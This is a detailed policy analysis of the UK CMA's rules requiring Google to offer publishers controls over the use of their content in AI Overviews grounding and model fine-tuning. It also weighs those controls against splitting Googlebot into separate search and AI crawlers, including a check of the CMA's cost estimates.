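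Under either account, Google could leave a website out of its AI answers without changing the list of links. If AI Overviews use FastSearch, Google already collects pages for its answers separately from the pages it lists, and it could filter out the website's pages at that stage. If they use the ordinary results, Google could filter out those pages after ranking, when it chooses what to give the model.

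A commentary in Tech Policy Press interpreted the FastSearch finding as a sign that grounding may need only a smaller set of targeted, high-quality websites rather than Google's entire index. But the finding only concerns how many documents come back for a query, which may be few even if Google has to choose them from a vast collection. That number does affect how much an opt-out matters, because losing one page removes a larger share of the material when a model reads ten pages than when it reads a hundred.

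The plaintiffs had also asked the US District Court for the District of Columbia to give publishers more choice over how Google uses their content. Mehta refused because the request was unrelated to Google's unlawful acts, which concerned the contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. He also thought it was too much like regulation for a court to impose. Neither reason implies that Google couldn't build an opt-out.

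### From "massive complexity" to "achievable"

Before January, Google told the CMA that a grounding control was technically feasible but that developing it would involve "massive complexity". It said the control would need direct integration with the systems for crawling, indexing and serving. This is plausible, because Google has to read the publisher's instruction when it crawls, store it in the index and obey it when somebody searches. Google said the cost was inherently uncertain, but lower than that of separate crawlers.

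By 25 February, two weeks after the remark about a "huge engineering project", Google was calling the control "achievable" and saying it could be useful to publishers. These statements are compatible, since a huge project can still be achievable. But Google's incentives had changed. In February it was arguing that the grounding control was better than crawler separation, so it had a reason to present the control as workable.

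The CMA had doubted from the start that the work would be as extensive as Google suggested, mainly because Google can already read the nosnippet tag and follow it when generating an answer. The CMA concluded that a new control would largely work within Google's existing systems. It also noted that Google had built Google-Extended as an entirely new control, and had been evaluating finer controls over its use of content in Search since at least April 2024. The published document omits how long Google-Extended took to build and how soon Google thought the new control could go live, so outsiders cannot use those timelines to judge how complex the work would be.

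The new control is only partly comparable to the nosnippet tag, which withholds text from both readers and the model. Under the new control, Google has to show readers the preview while keeping the same text from the model in every Search feature that writes answers. This takes significant work but doesn't require a new kind of system, and by February Google was no longer suggesting that it did.

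### Ten pages, two of them withheld

Suppose Google retrieves ten pages about the swimming pool. Two belong to publishers that have opted out, the local newspaper and a regional one. Seven of the ten pages, including both newspapers' pages, give the date when the pool will close. Without the newspapers, the model still has five pages with the date, so the Overview gives the same answer and the person searching doesn't notice the omission.

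The reason for the closure is harder to get from other sites. The council says it is saving money, but the local newspaper has obtained a survey showing that the roof is unsafe. No other site has that story, so once Google leaves out the newspaper's article, none of the eight remaining pages mentions the roof.

Google might then show no Overview, or one that mentions only that the pool is closing. It might also present the council's explanation as settled fact. Google's quality checks could easily miss the problem, because the remaining pages are consistent and the council looks like a reliable source. The newspaper's headline about the roof would still appear in the ordinary results underneath, contradicting the summary. A grounding control could therefore cause the kind of fragmented and confusing experience that Eden warned about.

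How often a fact disappears from the model's material depends on how many pages report it. If the two opt-outs fell at random among the ten pages, a fact on only one page would disappear one time in five, and a fact on two pages one time in 45. A fact on three or more pages could not disappear. But publishers won't choose at random. One told the CMA that it would use the new controls to withhold its higher-value content. For a newspaper, that presumably includes exclusives, so the facts most likely to go missing are the ones Google would find hardest to replace.

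Suppose a third site that has not opted out rewrites the roof story. Google retrieves the rewritten version, and the Overview gives the real reason with a link to that version. If the rewrite is accurate, people who search lose very little. The newspaper loses the credit and the link, and could end up worse off than if it had not opted out.

The CMA's ban on getting round an opt-out would probably not help the newspaper, because Google crawled the rewritten story on another site as usual. Many respondents also objected to the exception for open datasets, which could contain their articles, but the CMA kept it because anyone can use such datasets. The exception matters less for the morning's news, because someone has to compile and release a dataset before Google can use it.

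Copying also makes it hard for publishers to check whether Google is respecting their choice. Google argued that independent testing was unnecessary because publishers could enter prompts about their own articles and see whether the material appeared. If the roof story appears, the newspaper may not be able to tell whether Google ignored the opt-out or found the copy, although the links would offer a clue. The story's absence would also prove little, because the same prompt can produce a different answer next time. Later in the same document, Google itself used this variability to argue against page-level controls.

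### The effect on people who search

Before Google publicly warned in January of a fragmented or confusing Search experience, it had not told the CMA specifically how the grounding control would harm users. Its earlier submissions asked the CMA to consider harm to users and the wider effect on the Search experience, but seem to have done so only in general terms. Google also said that AI Overviews and AI Mode could not use an opted-out publisher's content to give accurate, up-to-date answers with citations. This is true, but it mostly describes what publishers want the control to do.

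The CMA made a better case for the harm than Google had. It accepted that AI answers might get worse with less material to draw on, and that people might then spend longer searching and trust the answers less. Google has so many British users that even a few extra seconds on the affected searches could cost them millions of pounds a year in total.

The CMA nevertheless thought the risk of significant harm was small. Google's index is so large that it will often contain something to replace a missing page. The CMA also expected Google to make deals with important publishers to keep their content, because it has the money and wants its answers to be good.

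The CMA's conclusion is convincing for most everyday queries, but weaker for original reporting and specialist reviews, where one site may have the only good answer. With a large index, Google can still find the pool's closing date if some sites opt out, because many others report it. It can't replace the roof survey if the only newspaper that has it opts out. A deal could fill the gap, but Google seems unlikely to negotiate with every local newspaper. The CMA recognised that searching could become harder if a significant number of key publishers opted out, though it considered this unlikely.

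Google can also limit the damage by not showing an Overview when the material available for it is poor. The person searching then gets only a list of links. Reid testified that people who use AI Overviews search more and are more satisfied with their results, and that the number of Google searches in the United States had risen by 1.5% to 2% since Google introduced the feature. More searching could be a good or bad sign, because people also search again when the first answer doesn't help. But if Reid is right about satisfaction, some people will be less satisfied without an Overview, even when the links are good.

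### Opting out one page at a time

Google reused its January wording in its February response, when it objected to page-level controls. It said these would mean "constantly crawling and re-crawling content" as publishers switched pages in and out. This would raise costs for Google and then for publishers, whose servers have to handle the visits. Google said the controls might also confuse users and fragment their experience.

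The argument about crawling has some basis. A site-wide instruction can go in robots.txt, which Google can check once for the whole site. A page-level instruction is usually in the page's code, so Google learns of a change only when it fetches that page again. If a newspaper withheld every story from AI Overviews for a day and then released it, Google would have to fetch each story again to detect the change.

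But Google already works this way with other tags. As the CMA understood it, a new noindex tag takes effect only after Google re-crawls the site, and Google offers a Search Console tool that temporarily hides a page sooner. The CMA suggested extending that tool so that publishers could quickly remove a page from AI answers only. Publishers could then notify Google directly instead of waiting for a re-crawl.

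Guardian Media Group also thought a page-level tag was feasible, because Google already reads several tags from a page's code. Google can also read instructions that a server sends along with images and PDF files, which have no page code to put a tag in. Guardian Media Group said that those who complained about how hard this would be in robots.txt had ignored these other options. In its final decision, the CMA said it had seen no evidence that page-level controls would need more crawling.

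Google also objected that withdrawing a page might not fix a systematic factual error, because AI answers vary from one occasion to the next. That is correct, since the error could come from another page or from the model. But publishers may have other reasons to withhold a page. A newspaper that wants people to click on its roof investigation would benefit from the control even if every AI Overview were accurate.

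Publishers can already cause the same fragmentation one page at a time by using nosnippet, which leaves gaps in AI answers, and Google did not say that this had confused anyone. The precedent is imperfect, because nosnippet reduces traffic so much that many publishers probably avoid it. A control that reduced traffic less would leave more gaps, and people might start to notice them.

After the consultation, Google told the CMA that it could introduce page-level controls within Search but would need nine months to do so. It now worried instead that the industry might agree on another standard, leaving both Google and publishers with the wrong one. This could happen, since the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that sets technical standards for the internet, has a working group on how websites should express their preferences about AI. Google also said it would be disproportionate to make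 the controls automatable, fast-acting or compatible with other systems. The CMA's summary of these later discussions does not mention fragmentation.

The CMA kept and strengthened the requirement for page-level controls because it still expected them to let more publishers opt out. The draft had mentioned the requirement only in the explanatory notes, but the final version put it in the rule itself, with a separate compliance date. The CMA also added that the controls over grounding must be efficient as well as effective, because a control that was difficult to use would bring few of the benefits. It would consider changing the page-level requirement if a new industry standard emerged.

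The CMA did not say how quickly Google must act on a page-level opt-out, and planned to discuss the design with Google during the implementation period. Speed matters little if a newspaper knows in advance what it wants to withhold, because it can put the tag on the roof investigation before publishing, and Google will find the instruction on its first visit. But if the newspaper opts out only after seeing an AI Overview garble the story, people may keep reading the wrong version until Google acts.

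## Keeping a website's text out of the models

Google's strongest technical argument against an opt-out is that leaving the local newspaper out of training changes the model itself, and Google may use the same model to rank the newspaper in ordinary search results. Leaving the newspaper out of an AI Overview changes only the material for one answer.

Google can train on the newspaper's archive at two stages. The first is pre-training, which produces the Gemini foundation models. It uses the Google Common Corpus, a dataset that the US District Court for the District of Columbia traced to a store of public web pages Googlebot has visited in recent months. The second is fine-tuning for Search. Google-Extended keeps a site's text out of pre-training, but in January 2026 no setting kept it out of fine-tuning. The CMA added that this gap mattered only as far as Google does fine-tune on publishers'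 text ("to the extent that occurs"), and it did not publish how much of that text Google uses for this purpose.

### The shared-model argument

Google objected to the CMA that its fine-tuned models also interpret queries and rank pages. If a newspaper withholds its archive from fine-tuning, those models may become worse at judging what the newspaper's pages are about, and Google may then rank those pages too low.

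Google objected to applying the opt-out only to the models that write answers. It called this a "false dichotomy", because a model built for one job can later take on another. Google said that to keep the two kinds apart, it would probably have to develop and maintain duplicate models to get the same improvements in quality. It would therefore either train a shared model without the withheld text, and risk worse rankings, or pay for two models.

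In its February response, Google added that these models were becoming "increasingly integrated" into how Search understands and categorises web content. It said an opt-out would damage innovation by preventing Google from using the models for other tasks. In the published argument, Google did not estimate how many sites would drop in the results, or how far.

Two publishers, DMG Media and Guardian Media Group, replied that the generative and ranking systems were already distinct and could stay that way without a major technical burden. Guardian Media Group based this partly on the wording of the consultation document, which reported that Google would need duplicates to "maintain the hard distinction" between the two. The group reasoned that Google can only maintain a distinction that already exists, so merging the models would be a choice. This is a fair inference, but it depends on the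 word "maintain" in the CMA's summary of what Google said, and neither publisher can see inside Google's systems.

Maintaining duplicate models may also cost less than it sounds. Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, testified in the US antitrust case that pre-training happens once and that later training modifies the result. Two models could therefore share the same pre-trained base and differ only in their fine-tuning. Google would still have to test, update and run both, which would be a noticeable expense for a search engine of its size.

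### Ranking a page that no model has learned from

A ranking model's score for a page depends on the query, the page and the model's parameters, which are the numbers it learned during training. A training opt-out can change the parameters, but the page stays in Google's index, and the model can still process its text.

Google can rank a page without having trained its models on it, and it routinely does. If the newspaper publishes its story about the unsafe roof at nine o'clock, Google can list it within minutes, long before it could retrain a large language model.

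A smaller loss of accuracy could remain, because models tend to do worse on text that differs from their training data. For example, everyone in a town might call the swimming pool "the Baths", a name that appears in print mainly in the local newspaper's archive. A model trained without the archive might fail to connect a search for the pool with a headline about the Baths, unless it can infer the meaning from the rest of the article. The risk should be greatest for sites with their own vocabulary, such as those in a minority language or a narrow technical field.

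Such an error changes the ranking only if another page scores almost as well. In the earlier example, the newspaper's story scored 0.9 and the council's press release 0.7, so the story would still rank first after losing 0.03. But if three newspapers had covered the story and scored 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88 (also invented numbers), the same loss would move the first one to third place. Google's warning is therefore more plausible for crowded topics, where many pages are almost equally good.

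The loss would also not be limited to the sites that opted out. If one local newspaper withholds its archive, the model can still learn how local news is written from hundreds of others. But if nearly all of them do so, the model may become worse at judging all local news, including articles from the few newspapers that stayed in. The argument is therefore stronger for the combined effect of many opt-outs than for the danger to any one publisher, which is what Google emphasised.

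Ranking models also learn from data other than publishers' text. PPC Land's *Google's RankEmbed system forced to share secrets in antitrust remedy* reports that the American court ordered Google to share the "user-side data" it uses to train, build or operate the RankEmbed ranking models. This data comes from people's use of Search, and a fine-tuning opt-out would not necessarily remove it.

Google also told the CMA that publishers had no realistic prospect of harm from fine-tuning, because fine-tuning teaches a model how to process information rather than what current information to display. This claim is in some tension with its warning about ranking. If fine-tuning teaches a general skill, a model can learn it from other sites' text, and one newspaper's absence should make little difference. But if Google needs the newspaper's own text to rank the newspaper properly, the model must be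 learning something particular to that site. Both claims could be true, since a model might pick up a site's vocabulary without retaining its facts, but the warning is still weaker the more general the skill is.

Google could measure the effect by fine-tuning two copies of a ranking model, one of them without text from a randomly chosen group of sites, and comparing where those sites appear for the same queries. As with a trial of the grounding control, it would need to repeat the test with larger groups.

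### What happened to text that publishers had withheld

Collins's testimony on 2 May 2025 showed that Google already had some experience of training without opted-out text. Bloomberg's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out* reports that Google's training opt-out covered only Google DeepMind's work. Diana Aguilar, a lawyer for the Justice Department, asked whether the search organisation could take a Gemini model and train it on data that publishers had withheld from training. Collins replied, "Correct — for use in search."

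Aguilar then asked how much more data the search organisation had than DeepMind had used. Collins didn't know, so she showed him an internal document from 26 August 2024 about generative AI in Search. According to the document, Google had started with 160 billion tokens (short words or other small units of text) and removed 80 billion of them because publishers had opted out. Judge Mehta asked whether opt-outs had removed half, and Collins confirmed it.

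The 50% figure probably means that publishers had withheld half of a selected part of Google's training data, rather than half of all of it, let alone half the web. That part may have included a large share of news and other professional publishing. The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) quotes Google as calling a public collection of 3 billion web documents "much smaller" than its own corpus. If 160 billion tokens had to cover even 3 billion documents, each would have only about 53 tokens, or two or three sentences.

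Collins confirmed that the search organisation could train on the withheld text, but this does not establish that it did. According to the Department of Justice, another internal document described an ability to pre-train Gemini models for Search on text that Google-Extended had filtered out. That is one side's reading of the evidence, and it also concerns only what Google could do. Mehta found that publishers could not opt out of having their content used to fine-tune Google's Search models. When he refused to order a remedy, he noted that no publisher had testified.

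The testimony shows that Google could identify text from sites that had opted out, remove it from one set of models and leave it available for another. That is much of what a fine-tuning control for Search would need to do. The testimony is weaker evidence that training opt-outs do no harm to ranking. Google Search kept working after publishers withheld all that text, but if the search organisation put some of it back, its models may not have lacked anything they needed.

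### Getting round the grounding opt-out

The publishers' main fear was that Google could train its models on their text instead of retrieving it. If a recipe site opts out of grounding, Google stops passing its pages to the model when somebody asks how to rescue a split sauce. But if Google has fine-tuned the model on the site's recipes, the model may still be able to explain the method, and the answer could link to another site instead.

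Google told the CMA that its AI answers rely heavily on retrieved pages, because what a model learned in training is often outdated. This reply is convincing for the newspaper's story about the roof, because Google would gain nothing by waiting weeks to train on a story people are searching for today. It is less convincing for recipes, repair instructions or local history, which stay true for years and which many sites explain in similar ways.

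Even for those subjects, a single site may have little effect on a model. The American court found that language models handle frequently seen information reasonably well but lesser-known facts poorly, and that they can lose information they were trained on. A model is therefore more likely to reproduce a common method for saving a sauce than one cook's unusual trick. But the owner of a site that published the common method may have trouble showing that the model learned it there.

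Guardian Media Group, like the News Media Association, expected more frequent fine-tuning to make grounding less valuable. Its source for the trend was a Microsoft blog for developers, which is weak evidence of what Google does. But the economic reasoning is sound even if the trend is slow. A publisher has less to sell if Google trains on its archive for free, even if it can withhold its articles from grounding.

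British publishers feared that a ban on retrieval would still let models learn from their work. American publishers had earlier faced the reverse problem. The remedy that the US government proposed in its case against Google would have let publishers opt out of training and fine-tuning model by model, but it did not clearly mention grounding. In May 2025, the *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2025) from the News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,200 publishers, asked the court to add grounding explicitly, because AI Overviews would otherwise go on using new articles.

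When the CMA asked whether to split Google-Extended into separate controls for training and grounding, Google called the idea "a free-rider's charter" because publishers could accept grounding, which can bring them traffic, and refuse the training that makes the products possible. That could happen, but Google benefits from a similar bargain. Google acknowledged in an internal document, which the Department of Justice quoted, that it could build such a large corpus partly because publishers let Googlebot crawl their sites to appear in Search. The CMA left Google-Extended as a single control.

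### How the CMA changed its mind

In January the CMA left fine-tuning within Search out of its draft. It focused on grounding because, it explained, AI answers are closely based on the pages Google retrieves. It described Google's warnings about ranking and duplicate models but did not say whether it accepted them.

By June the CMA had decided that fine-tuning was an important use of publishers' content and that publishers should be able to control it. It accepted that a control would strengthen their position in negotiations and make it harder for Google to get round a grounding opt-out. It thought the risk to ranking could be reduced and that, in any case, the benefits exceeded the costs. The final rule requires a control over the training of AI search features, which includes fine-tuning according to the accompanying notes.

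Publishers' objections prompted the change, but Google also made it easier. In discussions after the consultation, Google confirmed that it could prevent text from sites using Google-Extended from being "added back" when it fine-tuned models used only to write AI answers. That phrase fits the arrangement Collins had described a year earlier, in which DeepMind filtered out text that the search organisation could still use. Google also told the CMA that it did not expect to have to build another control.

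Google's later assurance can be reconciled with its February description of such a control as "unworkable". In its February objection, Google assumed that the models behind AI answers also did other jobs in Search, while its later assurance covered only models that do not. Still, the assurance shows that Google can separate generative from ranking models in at least some cases. The help page for the control it later built similarly distinguishes generating answers from understanding language.

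The CMA expected the extra cost to be modest because Google-Extended already covered training and Google would have to do some of the engineering for the grounding control anyway. The Consumer Choice Centre, an advocacy group, had warned that a separate training control could make Google's operations more complex and slow the improvement of its models. The CMA accepted that quality might suffer but did not expect a significant effect, again citing Google's large index and its ability to pay for content.

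That reasoning works better for training than it did for grounding. An AI Overview about the roof needs the one article that reports the survey, whereas a model being trained to understand local news can use thousands of articles about other things. The CMA removed from the published decision its main reason for expecting the wider costs to be modest, so outsiders can't tell whether it had measurements of the effect on ranking or relied on what Google told it.

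The original problem would seem to return if Google starts using one model both to write answers and to rank pages. Google's assurance covered models used "exclusively" to generate answers, but the rule applies to the models used to generate responses, without that qualification, so it would seem to cover a shared model too. Google would then have to train the shared model without the withheld text or keep a second one. If a publisher's ranking fell as a result, the ban on intentional demotion might not help.

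Google could also need duplicate models because the rule concerns AI answers shown to people in the United Kingdom, a reason it did not stress in its February argument. With grounding, Google can check a user's location before choosing which pages to give the model. It can't remove the newspaper's text from a trained model only for users in the UK. It would need either a separate UK model or one that left out the withheld text for everyone. The CMA recognised that limiting the fine-tuning control to British users might add some cost, but noted that Google-Extended already works worldwide and that Google was free to comply more broadly.

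### Text a model has already learned

Google told the CMA that it could not feasibly remove a site's text from models that had already learned from it. This is credible because training adjusts a model's parameters a little at a time over an enormous number of examples, so the site's text does not sit in one place where an engineer could delete it. Guardian Media Group, a publisher, also noted that AI developers and researchers had often said they could not delete specific material from a model, and it asked Google to explain any method it had found.

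The CMA did not require removal, so an opt-out applies only to later training. If the newspaper opts out today, Google should leave its archive out when it next fine-tunes a model for AI answers. But that model may be built on a version of Gemini trained on the archive years ago. The archive's influence would fade only as Google replaced its older foundation models with new ones trained without it. A publisher that had used Google-Extended since 2023 would be in a better position than one that first opted out in 2026.

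Publishers also can't necessarily refuse training while still allowing grounding, because the CMA did not require separate controls for the two. Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use* reports that Google directs publishers to Google-Extended to opt out of training, and to its new control to opt out of grounding in Search. But Google-Extended also covers grounding in the Gemini assistant, so a newspaper that uses it to keep its archive out of training gives up any readers the assistant would have sent it.

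## Using two crawlers instead of one

Supporters of crawler separation think it would shift power from Google to publishers. A local newspaper, for example, could block or allow the AI crawler on its own server instead of relying on a setting that Google designs and runs.

### What the newspaper could block and see

A crawler sends a name, called a user agent, when it requests a page. Googlebot sends the same name whether Google wants the page for its ordinary results or for an AI answer, so a website's server can't treat the two requests differently. Cloudflare (2026) suggested that Google could use separate names, such as "Googlebot-search" and "Googlebot-train".

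The newspaper could then turn the AI crawler away in two ways. It could add a line to robots.txt, which compliant crawlers follow but which doesn't block access. Or its server could refuse to send the page, which works even if the crawler ignores robots.txt, as long as it identifies itself accurately.

Publishers also have tools for finer choices. DMG Media's *CMA proposed conduct requirements in respect of Google's general search services* lists several, such as rules for particular pages, file types and countries, and delays on the crawling of breaking news. With separate crawlers, the newspaper could block Google's AI crawler from its roof investigation for a day and then let it in, without waiting for Google to build a setting for this. The newspaper could also charge for access, for example through Cloudflare's "pay per crawl" model, which lets a site admit a crawler, block it, or block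 it until its operator pays.

The newspaper's server log records each request with its time and the crawler's name. At present the log might show that Googlebot fetched the roof story at 9:04 and again at 11:30, but not why. Separate crawlers would reveal the purpose of each visit, information DMG Media wanted for negotiating payment. Guardian Media Group added that most publishers already have systems for monitoring crawlers and could watch Google's in real time instead of waiting for periodic reports.

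However, a log records when Google fetches a page, not how often it uses the page afterwards. Google might fetch the roof story once and use it in thousands of AI Overviews, or fetch it ten times and never use it. The number of fetches would therefore be a poor basis for a price. Google's own figures for appearances and clicks in AI features would be more useful, although the newspaper would have to trust them.

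### The case for splitting Googlebot

Supporters of separate crawlers mainly objected that the CMA's controls left Google in charge. Cloudflare argued that Google would decide how the controls worked and what publishers could learn about them, even though it has an interest in keeping its supply of content. The BBC and other respondents told the CMA that the controls would provide less useful data than separate crawlers and would do little to make publishers trust Google.

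DMG Media said that, under the controls, somebody has to check that Google separates the pages it may use for AI from those it may not, and keeps them separate. Publishers can't check this because they see only that Googlebot visited. DMG Media thought they would have to depend indefinitely on the CMA, which has limited resources and other work.

Another argument for two crawlers was that using one gives Google an advantage over other AI companies. Publishers can block OpenAI's crawler without losing much search traffic, but almost none can do without the traffic they would lose by blocking Googlebot entirely. In Cloudflare's data for December 2025 and January 2026, Googlebot reached about 1.8 times as many different web addresses as OpenAI's GPTBot and 167 times as many as the crawler of Perplexity, an AI search company. Some of that gap must reflect how much each company chooses to crawl.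 But a rival that has to pay for content, or do without it, is at a disadvantage if Google gets the same content through its search crawler. Guardian Media Group added that Google can spread the cost of one crawler over both search and AI, which a new AI company with no search business can't do.

Other companies already use separate crawlers for search and AI. Cloudflare named OpenAI and Anthropic as examples, and the Association of Online Publishers told the CMA that Microsoft and OpenAI do so too. These examples are good evidence that separation is technically possible, but weaker evidence of what it would cost to convert a search engine that already uses one crawler and one index for both purposes.

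Supporters disagreed about timing. The News/Media Alliance, the American publishers' group, wanted the CMA to split Googlebot immediately and called this the most proportionate remedy. The News Media Association, its British counterpart, wanted separation only as a fallback, and the European Publishers Council also asked for a credible route to stronger measures.

Cloudflare took the hardest public line. Two days after the CMA published its proposals, *Google's AI advantage*, a post by Palmieri and Hufnagel on the company's blog, called crawler separation "the only path to a fair Internet". Cloudflare's formal response was more flexible and included several pages of suggestions for improving the controls. The company sells tools for blocking crawlers, so it would probably gain customers if publishers had another Google crawler to manage. That is a reason not to treat it as a neutral expert,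 though its technical argument could still be right.

### "An extreme structural remedy"

In its February response, Google called crawler separation "an extreme structural remedy". It said that websites wanting to appear in AI answers could be crawled twice as much, while consumers would get no tangible benefit and publishers would get nothing better than the proposed control.

Competition lawyers distinguish structural remedies, which change how a business is organised, from behavioural ones, which regulate what it does. The usual structural remedy is to make a company sell part of its business. DMG Media also called crawler separation structural, but saw this as an advantage, because in merger cases competition authorities often prefer structural remedies as more durable and easier to enforce.

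The label fits poorly in either case. A company that sells a division no longer controls it, so the regulator doesn't need to keep checking how the company runs it. Under crawler separation, Google would still own both crawlers and all the data they collected. The remedy is therefore less extreme than Google suggested, but also less self-enforcing than DMG Media hoped.

Google had some support from its competitor Microsoft, which objected to the CMA about a legal requirement to separate crawlers, even though it reportedly separates its own by choice. Microsoft also runs a search engine with AI answers, so it may not have wanted the precedent.

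The other supporter was Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association. Its *Submission on Google's general search services* (2026) argued that a regulator should not redesign how companies index the web when a simpler control would achieve the same aim. The submission put Google's infrastructure and crawling costs "in the order of billions of pounds", citing the CMA's consultation document. Chamber of Progress seems to have misread that document, which gives a much lower figure for those direct costs and mentions billions only for Google's separate estimate of lost innovation.

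### What a second crawler would cost

Google estimated its direct costs at more than £150 million a year, averaged over five years. According to the CMA, these included building a second index and the systems to fill it, controlling which products could read it, and then paying for crawling, computing and storage. Google warned that the costs were very hard to forecast and its figures were "directional only". It also expected to pay for retraining its generative models on data from the new crawler alone, and cited estimates that training a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Cloudflare thought retraining was unnecessary because the rule could be limited to future training and grounding.

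Guardian Media Group compared the £150 million with Google's worldwide revenue of more than $346 billion a year. On those figures, separation would cost less than 0.1% of revenue. Google could afford that, but the CMA also had to ask whether a cheaper measure would work as well.

The group also complained that Google had assumed it would need to duplicate its infrastructure, when publishers only wanted separate permission for each use. Cloudflare similarly called separation "technically straightforward" and mainly a matter of using different names. Much of the disagreement about cost seems to come from the two sides imagining different systems.

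In the cheaper version, Google keeps one index and uses the second crawler's name mainly to find out whether it may use a page for AI. If the newspaper refuses, Google marks its stored copy as unavailable for AI answers. This is very close to the grounding control, except that the newspaper opts out by blocking a crawler. In the more expensive version, Google fetches the page twice and keeps two indexes, and the systems that write AI answers can read only the second. An inspector could check this version more easily, since the withheld article should not be in the AI index at all.

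Supporters also pointed out that Google already runs many crawlers. DMG Media counted 24, including programs that fetch a page only when a user asks for it, and suggested that Google could run one more. The CMA replied that Google's other crawlers were too small to be a useful comparison. Googlebot made about 50% of all web crawls in May 2025, while Google's image crawler made 3.3% and the rest made 4.3% combined. An AI crawler covering the whole web would be a much bigger project than most of the 24.

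### Checking the CMA's £25 million

Google told the CMA that other parties, such as publishers and the companies that host their sites, would face costs of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The CMA itself estimated that one part of this, sending additional data to Google's crawlers, would cost "at least £25 to £50 million annually" if crawling rose by 30%.

The CMA based the 30% on OpenAI's crawlers, which appeared to operate at about 30% of Googlebot's scale in July 2025. It also used Google's published index size of 100 million gigabytes and a price of $0.12 per gigabyte sent. In a footnote, it assumed that Google "ingests 30% of its index monthly". It counted no cost in the first year, discounted the costs of the next four years at 3.5% a year, and divided the total by five. The resulting annual average is about 73% of the cost in a normal year.

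The result depends on what the 30% refers to. If the new crawler fetches an amount equal to 30% of the index every month, the CMA's figure is about right. But if Googlebot now fetches 30% of the index every month, a 30% increase adds only 9% of the index. The table shows both calculations, at an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound.

| Step | Extra crawling equals 30% of the index | Extra crawling equals 30% of the existing crawl |
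|---|---|---|
| Extra data each month | 30 million GB | 9 million GB |
| Extra data each year | 360 million GB | 108 million GB |
| Cost in a normal year, at $0.12 per GB | $43 million | $13 million |
| The same cost in pounds | £33 million | £10 million |
| Average over five years, after discounting | £24 million | £7 million |

The CMA's figure therefore seems to rest on the first reading. This is consistent with a 30% increase only if Googlebot already fetches as much data every month as the whole index contains. The footnote is ambiguous enough to allow that, but the CMA did not say so. On the second reading, £24 million is what websites would pay if crawling doubled, which was Google's worst case. The CMA doubled the amount of data to get its upper figure of £50 million. Doing the same on the second reading gives about £15 million.

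Other assumptions could matter as much. The CMA used a list price for small amounts of data sent from Europe to North America, and large websites may well pay less. Google's index covers the whole world, so British publishers would bear only part of the cost. Even £50 million a year is a few hundredths of a penny per page when spread over an index of hundreds of billions of pages.

Google's crawlers account for about 4% of web traffic, according to Cloudflare data that the CMA cited. A 30% increase in their activity would add a little over 1% to a typical site's traffic, and a doubling would add about 4%. This is why Guardian Media Group could say the extra cost to its own site would be minimal while the CMA said the total cost would be significant.

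Total crawling seems unlikely to fall, although DMG Media thought it might because many publishers would block the AI crawler. The CMA found that Googlebot crawled about as much after Google rolled out AI Overviews widely as before, so Google probably does little crawling now solely for AI answers. A publisher that blocked the AI crawler would avoid additional visits, but Googlebot would presumably keep visiting as often as it does today.

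The CMA separately estimated that the electricity for the extra crawling would cost Google £30 million to £45 million a year. This was a rough check on Google's costs, so it shouldn't be added to the £150 million. The CMA started with the electricity that Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives web pages, used for crawling, which was about 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year. It then scaled this up for Googlebot's larger share of crawling (45% of requests, against 0.04%) and for the images and code that Googlebot collects as well as text.

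Together, those two adjustments multiply the starting figure by about 56,000, which gives roughly 0.56 terawatt-hours a year for Googlebot. Thirty per cent of that is 0.17, close to the CMA's published figure of 0.15. So the electricity estimate appears to use 30% of the existing crawl, and the doubt about the £25 million does not affect it. But the estimate could still be badly wrong because it multiplies one small organisation's electricity use by 56,000, and the CMA itself called it "highly illustrative".

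Correcting the £25 million figure would not change which remedy is cheaper, because separate crawlers would still visit many pages twice, whereas a grounding control needs little or no extra crawling. But it would reduce the difference in cost, which the CMA later relied on. When publishers objected in the consultation that Google need not duplicate its infrastructure, the CMA replied that the cost of duplicated crawling could be decisive by itself, and cited its earlier check. If websites would pay £7 million instead of £25 million, that reply is weaker, and the case against separation depends more on Google's own estimate.

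### Why the CMA preferred the controls

The CMA's rules require it to choose the least onerous of equally effective remedies, so even a small difference in cost is enough to decide between them. But if separate crawlers would work better, the CMA would have to ask whether the improvement was worth the money. Its conclusion therefore depended more on how well the remedies worked than on the exact cost of crawling.

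In June the CMA confirmed its view that the two were "comparably effective". It accepted that separate crawlers might give publishers more data, but thought the final rule already required Google to provide what they needed. It also accepted that separate crawlers could support outside tools and content marketplaces, but thought these unnecessary if the controls were efficient. It noted that Cloudflare and the European Publishers Council had themselves recognised that well-designed controls could help publishers.

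The CMA's best argument was that the newspaper couldn't tell from its log whether Google had respected its opt-out. Google's search crawler would still fetch a copy of the roof investigation, which Google could give to the model writing an AI Overview. Whether or not it did, the log would show a visit from the search crawler and none from the AI crawler.

DMG Media argued that Google could not recombine the data in this way, because its AI crawler would never have fetched the withheld article. But the search crawler would still have a copy, and somebody would have to inspect Google's systems to make sure that copy stayed out of AI answers, as they would with a grounding control. DMG Media partly conceded this when it said there would still be "scope for circumvention".

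Google can also get content without crawling. Movement for an Open Web pointed out that crawling was only one of five methods the CMA had identified, and warned that a rule limited to Google's crawlers would not cover the other four. Splitting Googlebot would not affect an article that reached Google through a data feed, for example, so the CMA's ban on getting round an opt-out would still be necessary.

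Crawler separation has some advantages that the CMA may have undervalued. A publisher could block Google's AI crawler immediately, with the same tool it uses for OpenAI's. It would also have its own record of when the AI crawler visited, which might help in a dispute even if it couldn't prove how Google used the page. These advantages would matter most if Google's controls turned out to be slow or confusing, so the News Media Association's idea of keeping separation as a fallback is quite sensible. The CMA did not commit to this, but it has a legal duty to keep the rule's effectiveness under review.

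### Whether separation would break Search

Google's published response does not explain how splitting Googlebot would stop Search from working. The search crawler could still visit the same pages, and Google could still index and rank them.

Some robots.txt files allow Googlebot by name and block every crawler they don't list. If Google gave its search crawler a new name, sites with these files could disappear from ordinary results until their owners updated them. Google could avoid this by keeping the name Googlebot for search and giving the new name to the AI crawler. The same sites would then drop out of AI answers instead, possibly without their owners having chosen this.

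Two crawlers could also make the results page inconsistent. Suppose the newspaper corrects its roof story at noon. If the search crawler returns five minutes later but the AI crawler doesn't return until evening, the corrected headline might appear beneath an AI Overview based on the old version. Google could reduce this problem by coordinating the visits, or by using one copy for both purposes when a publisher allows both. Sharing a copy would also avoid much of the duplicate crawling, but outsiders would find it harder to verify that the two systems were separate.

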